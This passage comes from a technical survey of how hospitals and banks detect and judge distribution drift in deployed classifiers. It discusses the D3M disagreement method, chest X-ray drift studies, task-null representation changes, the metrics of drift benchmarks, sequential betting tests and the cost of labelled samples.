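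This is why it ignores some harmless shifts. In scenario 1, group B doubles in size, but both groups have a confidence of 0.9, so the average disagreement stays at 10% and there is no reason for an alarm. The same change pushed the population stability index almost to its usual alarm level.

### What the guarantees cover

The proofs concern an idealised version of D3M that searches through every classifier with low training error. The old disagreement is the highest rate at which any of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed model on the original population. The new disagreement is the highest such rate on the new population.

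If no classifier disagrees more on the new population than on the old one, the false alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, for any number of new cases. If disagreement is higher on the new population, the method detects the change with high probability given enough new cases, and it needs fewer cases when the increase is larger.

These two results leave a gap, because some classifier may disagree more on the new population while the highest disagreement rate stays the same or falls. The detection rate is then about as low as the false alarm rate, however many cases the hospital collects. Nguyen and colleagues show that this can happen when the deployed model was poor to begin with, and they recommend training it well.

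Three assumptions limit the guarantees further. The extra term in the false alarm rate is small only if the training set is large compared with the complexity of the model, which is doubtful for big neural networks. The proofs also assume that the inputs fully determine the label, although two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Most importantly, they assume that the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same after deployment, which excludes real concept drift.

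### Results on hospital data and other benchmarks

Nguyen and colleagues first tested D3M on three data sets where accuracy was known to drop: heart patients from other hospitals, a new collection of everyday photographs, and tissue slides from another hospital. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm on batches of 50 cases. Black-box shift detection compares score distributions, much like the Toronto monitor. Detectron is an older disagreement method that needs the training data and retrains models for each new batch.

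| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

D3M beat the score comparison on all three datasets, but a classifier trained to distinguish old cases from new ones did best on the heart data, with a detection rate of 98%. D3M's results there varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points. With 200 cases, D3M's detection rate was at least 99% on every dataset.

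These rates are optimistic. The researchers chose the method's settings for each data set partly by how often those settings detected the shift being tested, and a hospital cannot tune a monitor on a change that has not happened yet. They also discarded runs with a false alarm rate above 10% on the original population. A hospital could do the same, but it would have to measure the false alarm rate before relying on the monitor.

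The hospital data tested how the methods responded to harmless change. The locked model kept its performance from 2018 to 2021, so every alarm in those years counted as false, and D3M raised fewer than the other methods. This period included the first half of 2020, when the share of patients who died within 14 days rose from 3.5% to 4.5%. Raising no alarm was right if only the model's overall performance matters, but a hospital might still want to know about such a change.

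To create a harmful shift, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the shift. This was an easy case because the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, so even a model that predicted survival for everybody would have dropped from about 99% accuracy to 92%. The experiment does not show how D3M would do on a subtler change, such as the missing BNP tests in Toronto.

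### What D3M still cannot detect

D3M uses only the inputs and a network that stays fixed after training, so its disagreement rate would not change in scenario 2. It can also miss errors when the inputs change, because all the alternative predictions come from one network trained on one set of labels, and only its last layer varies between them. If patients with a new disease have laboratory results that the network associates with a mild infection, nearly every draw will predict survival.

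## Chest X-ray classifiers: testing whether an alarm tracks harm

COVID-19 often causes hazy patches in both lungs, a pattern that was uncommon on chest X-rays before March 2020. Ontario's hospitals also saw fewer patients with other illnesses that spring. Both changes were obvious to radiologists. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested whether automatic monitors would detect them at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga.

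### COVID-19 in the X-ray archive

They used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults from 2016 to 2020. A neural network gave each X-ray a score for 14 findings, including pneumonia. The labels came from software that extracts the findings from radiologists' written reports. Three monitors applied the maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel test described in the previous section, to different numbers:

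- The image monitor used a second network, which compresses each X-ray to 512 numbers without looking for any disease.
- The output monitor used the classifier's 14 scores.
- The combined monitor used both.

For the pandemic, Kore and colleagues repeatedly compared 500 recent X-rays with 500 older ones, leaving 30 days between the two periods. The combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with some delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed.

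Kore and colleagues conclude that measured performance is a poor way to detect drift. A team deciding whether to update its model would instead conclude from the same result that an alarm alone doesn't justify an update, because the monitor raised one while the classifier seemed to be working as well as before. Kore and colleagues suggest using such an alarm as a reason to measure performance again.

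The stable AUROC is also weaker evidence than it looks. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, and an average over all of them can stay stable while performance on one falls. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, but F1 for individual findings changed more. The software that produced the labels may also have been less accurate on reports about a new disease.

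Labelled samples can also mislead when they no longer match the patients. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women, the usual mix of its patients. The measured error rate is 11%. If women become 90% of patients and the sample stays the same, the hospital will still measure 11%, although the true rate is now 19%. Kore and colleagues give a similar example to show that a drift alarm can be useful even to a team with prompt labels.

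### How many X-rays a monitor needs

Kore and colleagues also simulated changes by replacing part of a sample with patients of one kind. With 4,000 images per sample, the combined monitor raised an alarm only when they replaced 40% of the new sample with men. If half the patients were men originally, 70% would have been men after the replacement. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half the sample.

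Trillium's archive contains about 4,000 usable X-rays per month, so a small hospital might need many months to collect a sample that large. The pandemic alarms came from samples of 500, so COVID-19 must have changed the X-rays far more than a change in the ratio of men to women does.

The monitor detected a shift when 5% of the sample was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but when the replacements were over 65, it needed 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain this difference, but the groups' starting shares may explain part of it. Young adults were 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the sample with them raises their share to almost 11%. Patients over 65 were 62%, and the same replacement raises their share only to 64%. Starting shares cannot be the whole explanation, because the monitor detected additional inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than additional outpatients (19%).

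The output monitor was nearly as sensitive as the combined one. By contrast, the score comparisons by Roschewitz and colleagues, discussed in the section on churn, missed almost every change in the ratio of men to women. Their classifiers scored only pneumonia and their test samples had at most 1,000 images, which may explain much of the difference.

### Detectable, task-relevant and harmful shifts

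A shift is detectable if a statistical test on the monitored numbers can distinguish new cases from old ones. It is task-relevant if it changes what the classifier returns. It is harmful if it worsens a named measure of performance by more than an agreed amount. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write the last condition as

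risk on new data > risk on old data + tolerance

where the risk is the average of a chosen loss, such as the share of wrong predictions. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 13% is benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that this distinction matters more for alarms than the one between covariate shift and base-rate shift, since either kind can be harmless.

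Detectability and harm can occur separately. Scenario 1 of the first section was detectable and changed the distribution of scores, but accuracy stayed at 90%. Scenario 2 was harmful but undetectable without labels.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that classifies tissue images as tumour or normal. Their reference data came from three hospitals that use the same type of scanner, and they compared it with data from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner. The maximum mean discrepancy was about 25 times its normal level at both, but the model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose slightly at the other.

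The scores moved towards 0.5 at the hospital where the model got worse and away from 0.5 at the one where it did not. A test that measures only the size of a score shift would probably have raised an alarm at both, so the direction of the shift was more useful than its size. Average confidence fell by only about three points at the hospital where the model failed, so the difference-of-confidences method would have estimated a three-point loss of accuracy, almost certainly far too little. With only two hospitals, it is unclear how often the direction would be a reliable guide.

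*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports harmless shifts in four tabular data sets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults. Five general-purpose detectors, one of which uses only the model's highest class probability, distinguished the new data from the old with an AUROC of at least 0.9, although accuracy had fallen by less than the study's harm threshold of 4.84 percentage points. That threshold depends on the number of labelled cases (1,280), so "harmless" means the loss was too small to confirm.

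### Changing the representation without changing the outputs

In all these examples, the data changed naturally or the researchers changed them, and the harm could only be measured afterwards. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed a change that is certain to be harmless and checked whether monitors raised an alarm.

They used two public chest X-ray classifiers, trained on different American collections. Each one converts an X-ray into 1,024 numbers, called the representation, and a final layer turns these into log-odds:

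z = Wh + b

Here h is the representation, W is a matrix of weights with one row per finding, b is a list of constants, and z contains the log-odds of each finding. Many different representations give the same z. Take a tiny classifier with three numbers in its representation, two findings and b = 0:

| Weights (W) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Enlarged heart | 0 | 0 | 1 |

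The log-odds of fluid are h₁ + h₂, so adding 3 to h₁ and subtracting 3 from h₂ has no effect on them. Badea and colleagues call such a change task-null. To construct one, they start with any direction v and remove the part that affects the outputs:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if there is one. In the example, if v is (4, 2, 1), subtracting the part that affects the outputs, (3, 3, 1), leaves (1, −1, 0). Any multiple of this remainder, such as (3, −3, 0), is task-null.

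Its counterpart, the task-aligned change, moves the log-odds by chosen amounts d with the smallest possible change to the representation:

Δh = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺d

To raise both log-odds by 0.5 in the example, the formula gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

| | Representation | Log-odds (fluid, heart) | Probabilities (fluid, heart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patient | (2, −1, −1) | 1, −1 | 73%, 27% |
| After the task-null change | (5, −4, −1) | 1, −1 | 73%, 27% |
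| After the task-aligned change | (2.25, −0.75, −0.5) | 1.5, −0.5 | 82%, 38% |

The task-null change is about seven times as long as the task-aligned one, so a monitor that compares representations would react more strongly to the change that doesn't affect the task.

### What the two monitors did

Badea and colleagues first constructed task-null changes for the five findings they studied, and later for all 18 outputs of each classifier. Seven of the 18, including those for masses and hernias, were effectively constant, so monitoring them would be pointless. They applied changes of three sizes to each of the two classifiers, using 2,000 X-rays from a collection neither had been trained on. No output moved by more than 0.00000000000005.

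The representation monitor, which runs a kernel test on a 64-number summary of the representation, raised an alarm for all six changes. The output monitor, which runs the same test on the log-odds of the five findings, raised none. The task-null changes were larger than most of the changes that real image corruptions caused, but not absurdly large.

The representation monitor also misses some changes, because its summary discards information. It raised no alarm when Badea and colleagues made task-null changes that lay entirely outside the 64 numbers.

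The task-aligned changes added 0.25, 0.5 or 1 to all the log-odds. The representation monitor detected five of the six changes, while the output monitor detected only three. Monitoring the outputs could therefore miss a change in them, at least with the 200 X-rays per window used here. These changes worsened calibration but left the AUROC exactly the same because they preserved the ranking.

Badea and colleagues then altered the images themselves in ten ways. They changed the brightness, contrast or gamma (a nonlinear change in brightness), added noise, blurred or rotated the image, lowered its resolution, blocked its centre, darkened its edges, or used a mixture of changes. They applied each alteration at three strengths and tested both classifiers under all 30 conditions, for 60 tests in total. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%.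 On unaltered images, each monitor gave false alarms in one or two of 30 tests per classifier, close to the intended 5%.

Badea and colleagues set no tolerance that would divide the conditions into harmful and harmless, so neither 97% nor 52% measures accuracy. The representations help to explain the gap between the two figures. In a typical condition, about 87% of the squared change in the representation lay in directions that have no effect on the five outputs. The other 13% is still about 26 times the share expected from a change in a random direction, so the effect of these image changes on the outputs was far from negligible.

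They conclude that when only the representation triggers an alarm, staff should check scanner settings, image processing and data sources. Staff should recalibrate the classifier or roll it back only with evidence from the outputs or labels, or under a rule agreed in advance.

### Predicting how much worse the classifier gets

The main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A predicted probability of 0.8 gives a squared difference of 0.04 if the patient has the finding and 0.64 if not, so lower is better. The score reflects both calibration and how well the model separates sick patients from healthy ones. After Badea and colleagues recalibrated the two classifiers on 4,000 other images, both had a Brier score of 0.056 on unaltered images.

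To test whether a signal predicts harm, they fitted a line relating the signal to the increase in the Brier score, using data from one classifier and nine of the ten kinds of image change. They then used the line to predict the increase for the other classifier under the remaining kind of change. They did this for all 20 combinations and compared the average error with that of a baseline that always predicts the average increase in the fitting data.

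The best signal was the shift in mean probability, with an error of 0.00679, less than half the baseline's 0.01478. Two other signals calculated from the outputs also beat the baseline after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the signals from the representation did not.

The order changed for other measures of harm. The table gives each signal's error divided by the baseline's, so a value above 1 means the signal did worse than the baseline.

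| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in mean probability | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Kernel comparison of probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Shift in mean log-odds | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Kernel comparison of log-odds | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Kernel comparison of representations | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The mean probability predicted the increase in the Brier score well, but it did worse than the baseline at predicting losses in AUROC and F1. Comparing the whole distribution of probabilities gave a smaller error than the baseline for all three measures, so the scores do carry some information about the AUROC and F1 losses. Badea and colleagues did not test the AUROC and F1 results for statistical significance, so the ranking of signals for those two measures is tentative.

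Some of these successes may not carry over to other data. Badea and colleagues split the shift in the mean representation into a part that affects the outputs and a part that does not. The second part was slightly better at predicting the loss of AUROC, although it cannot have caused the loss. That part and the loss probably both grew with the strength of the image change, and a hospital cannot count on a similar pattern when it buys a new scanner.

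### Why the mean probability tracked the Brier score

The Brier score is calculated from the same probabilities as the signal. If a patient's probability rises from p to p + δ and the outcome is y, the squared error changes by

(p + δ − y)² − (p − y)² = 2δ(p − y) + δ²

If the original scores are calibrated and δ is the same for everyone, the first term averages to zero because p − y does, and the Brier score rises by δ². Raising every probability by 0.1, for example, worsens the Brier score by 0.01 and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Shuffling the scores among patients would lower the AUROC to about 0.5 without changing the mean score. Real image changes are less uniform, and Badea and colleagues rightly note that the signal and the Brier score are not automatically linked.

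The argument also requires outcomes to stay the same while the scores move. This was true by design because every altered X-ray kept its original label, so any systematic shift away from the calibrated scores was an error. In a hospital, scores may rise because more patients are ill, as happened with the German kidney-injury model. A monitor that estimated harm from the shift in the mean score would have reported harm there, although there was little or none.

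The experiment did not test real concept drift, since no condition changed the labels, or a change in how common a disease is. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested a change in disease frequency in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They estimated the performance of chest X-ray classifiers from the scores, with methods like those in the section on clinical risk models. The accuracy estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average for images from the collection used for training, and by about five for images from other collections. When they varied the share of patients with fluid around the lung from 5% to 95%, all the methods became unreliable as the share moved away from the original 38%.

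### Weak classifiers and artificial image changes

Before the experiment, Badea and colleagues set a minimum average AUROC of 0.75 over the five findings for their classifiers. Both fell short, at 0.733 and 0.714. The protocol had no rule for this case, so they kept both classifiers, disclosed the decision, and limited their claims to what the monitors measure.

The task-null result follows from the algebra, so it does not depend on the quality of the classifier. The ranking of signals might depend on it, because a weak classifier has less performance to lose and its scores may respond differently to a damaged image.

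They later repeated the experiment with two other networks, which reached 0.765 and 0.772. Both passed a new requirement of 0.70 and would also have met the average of 0.75. The comparison was easier for these networks because Badea and colleagues had trained the networks' final layers on 78,468 images from the same collection as the test images.

The main result held for the later networks. The representation monitor raised an alarm for all six task-null changes, and the output monitor raised none. For task-aligned changes, the representation monitor raised no alarms, and the output monitor detected all four of the larger changes. The shift in mean probability was again the best predictor of the Brier score, with an error 0.40 times the baseline's. But the representation signals now beat the baseline too, with errors 0.54 and 0.59 times the baseline's, so their failure in the main experiment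 may have been specific to the first two classifiers.

(Badea and colleagues also tried a second model that predicts the error on each image, but it explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors. That is too weak for a fair test of learned error estimators, some of which come with statistical guarantees on false alarms, as the next section describes.)

A further limitation is that the image changes are artificial, and Badea and colleagues do not claim that the changes imitate any particular hospital. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, measured how poor such imitations can be. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one maker's scanner, tested them on X-rays from another's, and tried to predict the change in performance by altering the brightness, contrast, gamma, sharpness or blur of the original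 images.

The best of these five alterations had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real change. Performance fell substantially from the Imaging Dynamics scanner to the Philips one, and the simple alterations underestimated the loss. Performance improved in the other direction, which the simple alterations failed to predict. Images that a generative model had redrawn as if they came from the other scanner had a correlation of 0.93. A monitor that correctly ranks blurred and darkened X-rays by harm may therefore still misjudge a real change of scanner.

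## Tests a monitor should pass before it triggers updates

Even a signal that tracks harm needs an alarm limit, a testing schedule and someone to respond to alarms. Before letting the monitor trigger updates, the team needs to know how many harmful changes it detects, how late it detects them, and how many of its alarms are false. Iovine and colleagues published a benchmark for these questions in November 2026. They ran ten drift detectors on 16 data streams to monitor the errors of a simple classifier in nine configurations.

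### Counting detections, false alarms and delay

The streams have known drift dates. Iovine and colleagues open a window of fixed length at each date. The earliest alarm in a window is a true detection, later alarms in the same window are repeated alarms, and any alarm outside the windows is a false alarm. Repeated alarms don't count against a detector. This gives three measures:

- true detection rate = true detections / number of drifts
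- false alarm rate = false alarms / (true detections + false alarms)
- normalised delay = average delay of the true detections / length of the window

The composite score multiplies them together:

score = true detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate) × (1 − normalised delay)

Suppose a stream has ten drifts and the window is 1,000 cases long. A detector catches six drifts after an average of 300 cases and raises two false alarms. Its true detection rate is 0.6, its false alarm rate is 2/8 = 0.25 and its normalised delay is 0.3, so its composite score is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.315. A detector that caught only three drifts, but immediately and without false alarms, would score 0.3. A hospital and a marketing department would probably choose different detectors, so the separate measures matter more than the composite score.

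Detection delay is measured only on the drifts a detector catches, so a detector can appear fast by catching only the obvious ones. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* therefore advises considering the delay together with the share of drifts detected. It also defines the false alarm rate differently, as false alarms per unit of time, so published rates are not always comparable.

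Iovine and colleagues also show how much a ranking of detectors can depend on the classifier. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, they compared three well-known detectors using an older composite score that rises with longer gaps between false alarms, shorter delays and fewer missed drifts.

| Classifier whose errors the detector watched | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
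| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM, which looks for a rise in the error rate, ranked first with the naive Bayes classifier and last with the Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that learns from one case at a time). It ranked first with naive Bayes despite missing about 70% of the drifts, because its false alarms were some 238,000 cases apart. A team should therefore test a monitor on the model that the monitor will watch, rather than rely on a ranking obtained with another model.

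All ten detectors use labelled errors, which they receive right after each prediction. A score monitor raises alarms before the labels arrive, so the team can tell true alarms from false ones only in retrospect. Real data also has no official drift dates, so in practice the team can list the periods in which performance, calculated from the late labels, fell by more than an agreed amount.

### What counts as drift depends on the window

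Every detector compares earlier cases with later ones. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that the choice of these cases determines what drift the detector finds. In their example, the average of a measurement climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Wherever the analyst cuts the 100 steps in two, the averages of the two parts differ by only about 5. A cut near the end describes the final state well and the starting state badly, and a cut near the start does the reverse. The Toronto hospital monitor had the same problem. It flagged April 2020 with a two-week window but found nothing when the researchers pooled the whole pandemic.

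They go further and call drift detection ill-posed, because nobody can verify most drift events in real data. The usual way to judge a detector, described in the section on payment fraud, is by the accuracy of a classifier that is reset after each alarm. They call this a fallacy, since newer training data can improve accuracy whether or not anything drifted. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) also concludes that accuracy after retraining is not a reliable measure of a detector.

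One experiment compared four models on 11 streams, with new training data arriving in batches. Two were plain random forests retrained at fixed intervals without a drift detector, one on recent cases and the other on all cases so far. The other two were forests designed for changing data, one of which uses drift detectors to decide when to replace its trees. One of the plain forests was the most accurate on every stream. A score trigger should therefore have to beat scheduled retraining before anyone adopts it.

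The objection that drift can't be verified is weaker if the team looks for harm to the model's performance. A bank can establish, a few months later, that its model caught 60% of fraud in March and 40% in April, even though nobody can say for certain when the "concept" of fraud changed.

### Fixing the harm measure and the deadline

Before looking at any alarms, the team should write down what counts as harm, including the measure, the tolerance, and the longest delay it can accept. Otherwise, it will be tempted to pick the measure on which the monitor does best.

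A measure that triggers updates should not move just because the outcome becomes more or less common. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on this base rate. In the base-rate example in the section on churn, accuracy fell from 90% to 85.5%, although the model still caught 69.2% of positive cases and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the others. Prati and de Faria recommend tracking those two rates instead. In their tests, a detector that did so raised no excess false alarms when only the base rate changed, unlike detectors that followed the error rate. The two rates are a good way to tell whether the model has got worse at recognising each class. A bank may still want an alarm when fraud doubles, but it should treat that as a business alarm, not a reason to retrain.

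The acceptable delay depends on how much harm each day does. In the fraud example where newcomers imitated genuine customers, the model let through 3,000 more frauds a month. A 30-day deadline would allow 3,000 extra missed frauds per incident, and a one-week deadline about 700.

### Replaying the past with the labels of the day

The next test is a replay. For each past date in turn, the team gives the monitor only the information the organisation had on that date and records whether it raises an alarm. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) evaluates fraud policies this way on three public data sets, using each payment's label only after a simulated delay has passed.

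If a bank's labels arrive four months late, a replay of 1 June can use labels only for payments made up to 1 February. The reference window, the alarm limit and any recalibration have to be based on that data. The inputs also have to be the values the model received on the day, because staff later correct records, and using the corrected ones would hide data faults that the monitor ought to find. The team uses the full set of labels only after the replay, to decide which alarms were true.

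The team should choose the monitor's settings on the earlier part of the history and test it on the later part, which the Toronto researchers do not seem to have done. The history should include some quiet stretches, because nobody can estimate false alarms from a single continuous decline. Most organisations will find only one or two harmful episodes in their records, as Mastercard did in each of its data sets, so a replay gives better evidence about false alarms than about detection.

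### Injecting each kind of drift

The team can measure detection by corrupting copies of its own labelled data. It should apply each change at several strengths to find the weakest one the monitor detects.

| Change | How to create it | What a score monitor should do |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of cases, no harm | Draw more cases of a type the model handles well | Stay silent, or lead only to a check |
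| New mix of cases, harmful | Draw more cases of a type the model often gets wrong | Raise an alarm |
| New base rate | Draw more cases with the outcome | Raise an alarm if the harm exceeds the tolerance |
| Data fault | Blank out one input for a random half of cases | Raise an alarm |
| Real drift with unchanged inputs | Change the labels in one group and leave the inputs alone | Nothing, because it cannot react |
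| No relevant change | Split a stable period at random, or make a change that cannot affect the outputs | Raise false alarms only at the intended rate |

The team should also inject real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Solozobov's fraud data already illustrated that a score monitor misses this drift, but running the test makes the team record the blind spot and whatever covers it, such as a monthly audit. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* records blind spots systematically, listing seven kinds of substitute signal and the types of drift each one misses.

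Checking a monitor's false alarm rate on quiet weeks takes more data than people expect. A monitor that raises no alarms in 52 such weeks could still have a true rate as high as 5.6% a week.

### Running the monitor without power to act

After the replay and the injections, the monitor should run on live data for a while, with its alarms logged but not acted on. This reveals problems that don't show up in stored data, such as a feed that arrives two hours after the monitor has run, or an alarm that goes off every Monday because the weekend's cases are different.

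The silent run takes longer when labels arrive late. A lender that runs the monitor silently for six months and waits a year for defaults can't judge the last alarm until eighteen months after the run begins. It could reasonably let alarms start an investigation before then, but it has no basis for letting them start an update.

By the end of the silent run, the team should have agreed what each alarm may set in motion:

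| What happened | First response | What would justify an update |
|---|---|---|
| Logs or inputs point to a data fault | Repair the source | Performance stays low after the repair |
| Scores shifted and the logs look normal | Label a random sample of recent cases | The sample shows harm beyond the tolerance |
| The number of flagged cases jumped | Have staff review some of them, and pause or adjust the threshold if they cannot cope | The sample shows harm that a new threshold cannot repair |
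| Labelled performance fell | Find the cause and send more decisions to people | A new model does better on recent labelled cases |
| No alarm | Carry on with the regular audit | The audit shows harm |

Under these rules, a score shift alone never starts an update.

### Testing every day

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. A team that runs 30 independent daily tests at this level has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of at least one false alarm in the month. Testing many inputs at once has the same effect. With 22 inputs, the number that Lafrance and colleagues monitored, independent tests at 5% would give at least one false alarm on 68% of days.

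Daily tests on a rolling two-week window are not independent, because each window shares thirteen days with the previous one. False alarms therefore come in clusters, but the average number of alarm days stays at 1.5 in 30.

The simple fix is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Thirty tests at 0.17% each keep the month's risk of a false alarm below 5%. But each new month brings another 5% risk, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. To keep the risk below 5% forever, the team has to give each later test a smaller share. In Deng's method, test number t gets 6/(π²t²) of the 5%, so the first test runs at 3% and the thirtieth at 0.003%.

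Statisticians have developed tests that allow continuous checking without a fixed number of looks. *WATCH* explains one family of them as a game of betting against the claim that nothing has changed:

1. Measure how strange each new labelled case is, for example by how far the prediction was from the outcome.
2. Compute its p-value, here the share of reference cases at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, this is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
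3. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.5 − p after each case. Small p-values increase the stake and large ones reduce it. Without a change the average multiplier is exactly 1, so no strategy can expect a profit.
4. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches 100.

The probability that the stake ever reaches 100 without a change is at most 1 in 100, however often anyone looks. If drift made every p-value 0.2, the stake would grow by a factor of 1.3 per case and pass 100 after 18 cases. (The actual method spreads its money over several bets, because nobody knows beforehand whether the p-values will get smaller or larger.)

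In tests on medical-spending data with a harmful change, the betting method raised an alarm after about 116 cases, while a comparable method that tracked the error rate took about 537. The betting method also reweights its reference cases when the mix of inputs changes mildly, which avoided alarms that an ordinary betting test raised. But it needs labels, which arrived immediately in these tests, so a bank would get the alarm later by the length of its label delay.

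*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that any detector with a cap on its probability of ever raising a false alarm must become more conservative over time, even if it knows exactly what the data looks like before and after the change. The alternative is to control the average time until a false alarm. A version of the betting method that aims for at least 20,000 cases between false alarms detected the medical-spending change after about 102 cases.

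For a monitor that will run for years, a limit on how often false alarms occur seems a better fit than a lifetime cap, since a hospital can plan for one false alarm a year but gains little from a limit on the chance of ever having one. A lifetime cap also fails in practice once somebody resets the monitor. Oda notes that a betting test's guarantee covers only the period up to the next alarm, after which the team has to divide its error allowance over the restarts. Oda's own betting test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect drift.

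### Continuous tests with few labels or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, test continuously for harmful shift before labels arrive. They train a second model to predict the size of the classifier's error on each case. They then use labelled cases to choose a cut-off for the predicted error above which most cases do have large errors. In production, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when it has risen by more than chance can explain.

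One test of a method for detecting harmful shifts used US census data and classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. A classifier was trained for each state on 2014 data and applied to the other states over five years. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors caught 1% of the harmful shifts.

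The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that the second model will not mark more harmless cases as errors in production than it did before. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments, but a team without labels can't check it for its own data. The guarantee covers only false alarms. Like PRODEM in the section on payment fraud, the test cannot react to scenario 2.

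A few labels change this. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the labels of many cases and a small labelled sample to correct the guesses:

estimated error = error on the unlabelled cases, judged by the guessed labels + (true error − error judged by the guessed labels) on the labelled cases

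If a second model's guessed labels give an error of 12% on the unlabelled cases, that figure can be corrected using the labelled sample. If the guesses give an error of 13% on that sample but the true error is 18%, the corrected estimate is 12 + (18 − 13) = 17%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, although a poor model does little to reduce the number of labels needed.

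In a test with increasingly noisy images, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error crossed the limit at step 600. The method that combined both kinds of image raised an alarm at about step 760, only about 40 steps before a method that used the labelled images alone. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many organisations would find too high.

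Both methods compare the limit with the average error since deployment, so they can be very slow to respond when a model is old. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 50 weeks, then 18%, and the tolerance is five percentage points. The average since deployment passes 15% only after 84 bad weeks, even if the monitor measures every week's error perfectly. A team that uses such a test should restart it regularly or switch to one based on recent error.

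### How many alarms are true

When harmful drift is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its error rates are good. Suppose harmful drift occurs in 5 of every 100 weeks, and a weekly test detects it 80% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other weeks. Over 100 weeks, the team can expect 4 true alarms and 0.05 × 95 = 4.75 false ones, so about 46% of its alarms are true. Iovine and colleagues define the false alarm rate as the share of alarms that are false, which is 54% for this monitor. The test's 5% rate is the share of weeks without harmful drift in which it raises an alarm.

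| Harmful weeks per 100 | Detection | False alarms in other weeks | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| 5 | 100% | 5% | 51% |
| 5 | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 14% |

Perfect detection barely helps, while a stricter limit helps a lot. However, a stricter limit will usually reduce detection somewhat, which the table doesn't include.

Checking each alarm against independent evidence is more effective. If the team follows each alarm with a check on labelled cases that also has 80% detection and 5% false alarms, 3.2 true and 0.24 false alarms remain per 100 weeks, so 93% of them are true. But the two steps together catch only 64% of harmful weeks. A team that replaces its model after every raw alarm would do so unnecessarily more than half of the time.

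### What a random sample of labels costs

Labels are often cheaper than teams assume. To notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 82%, the loss in scenario 2, the required sample is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.82 × 0.18)) / 0.08]² ≈ 105

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are for a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detection. In 105 random cases, the team expects 10 or 11 errors if nothing has changed, and about 16 or more should concern it. At ten minutes per record, labeling the sample takes one person about two and a half working days. A 1% test needs about 163 labels. Detecting a fall of only three points, from 90% to 87%, needs about 670 at the 5% level.

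This detects scenario 2, which no score monitor can detect, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the type of drift. It works only where staff can get labels early, so it can't be used for new loans.

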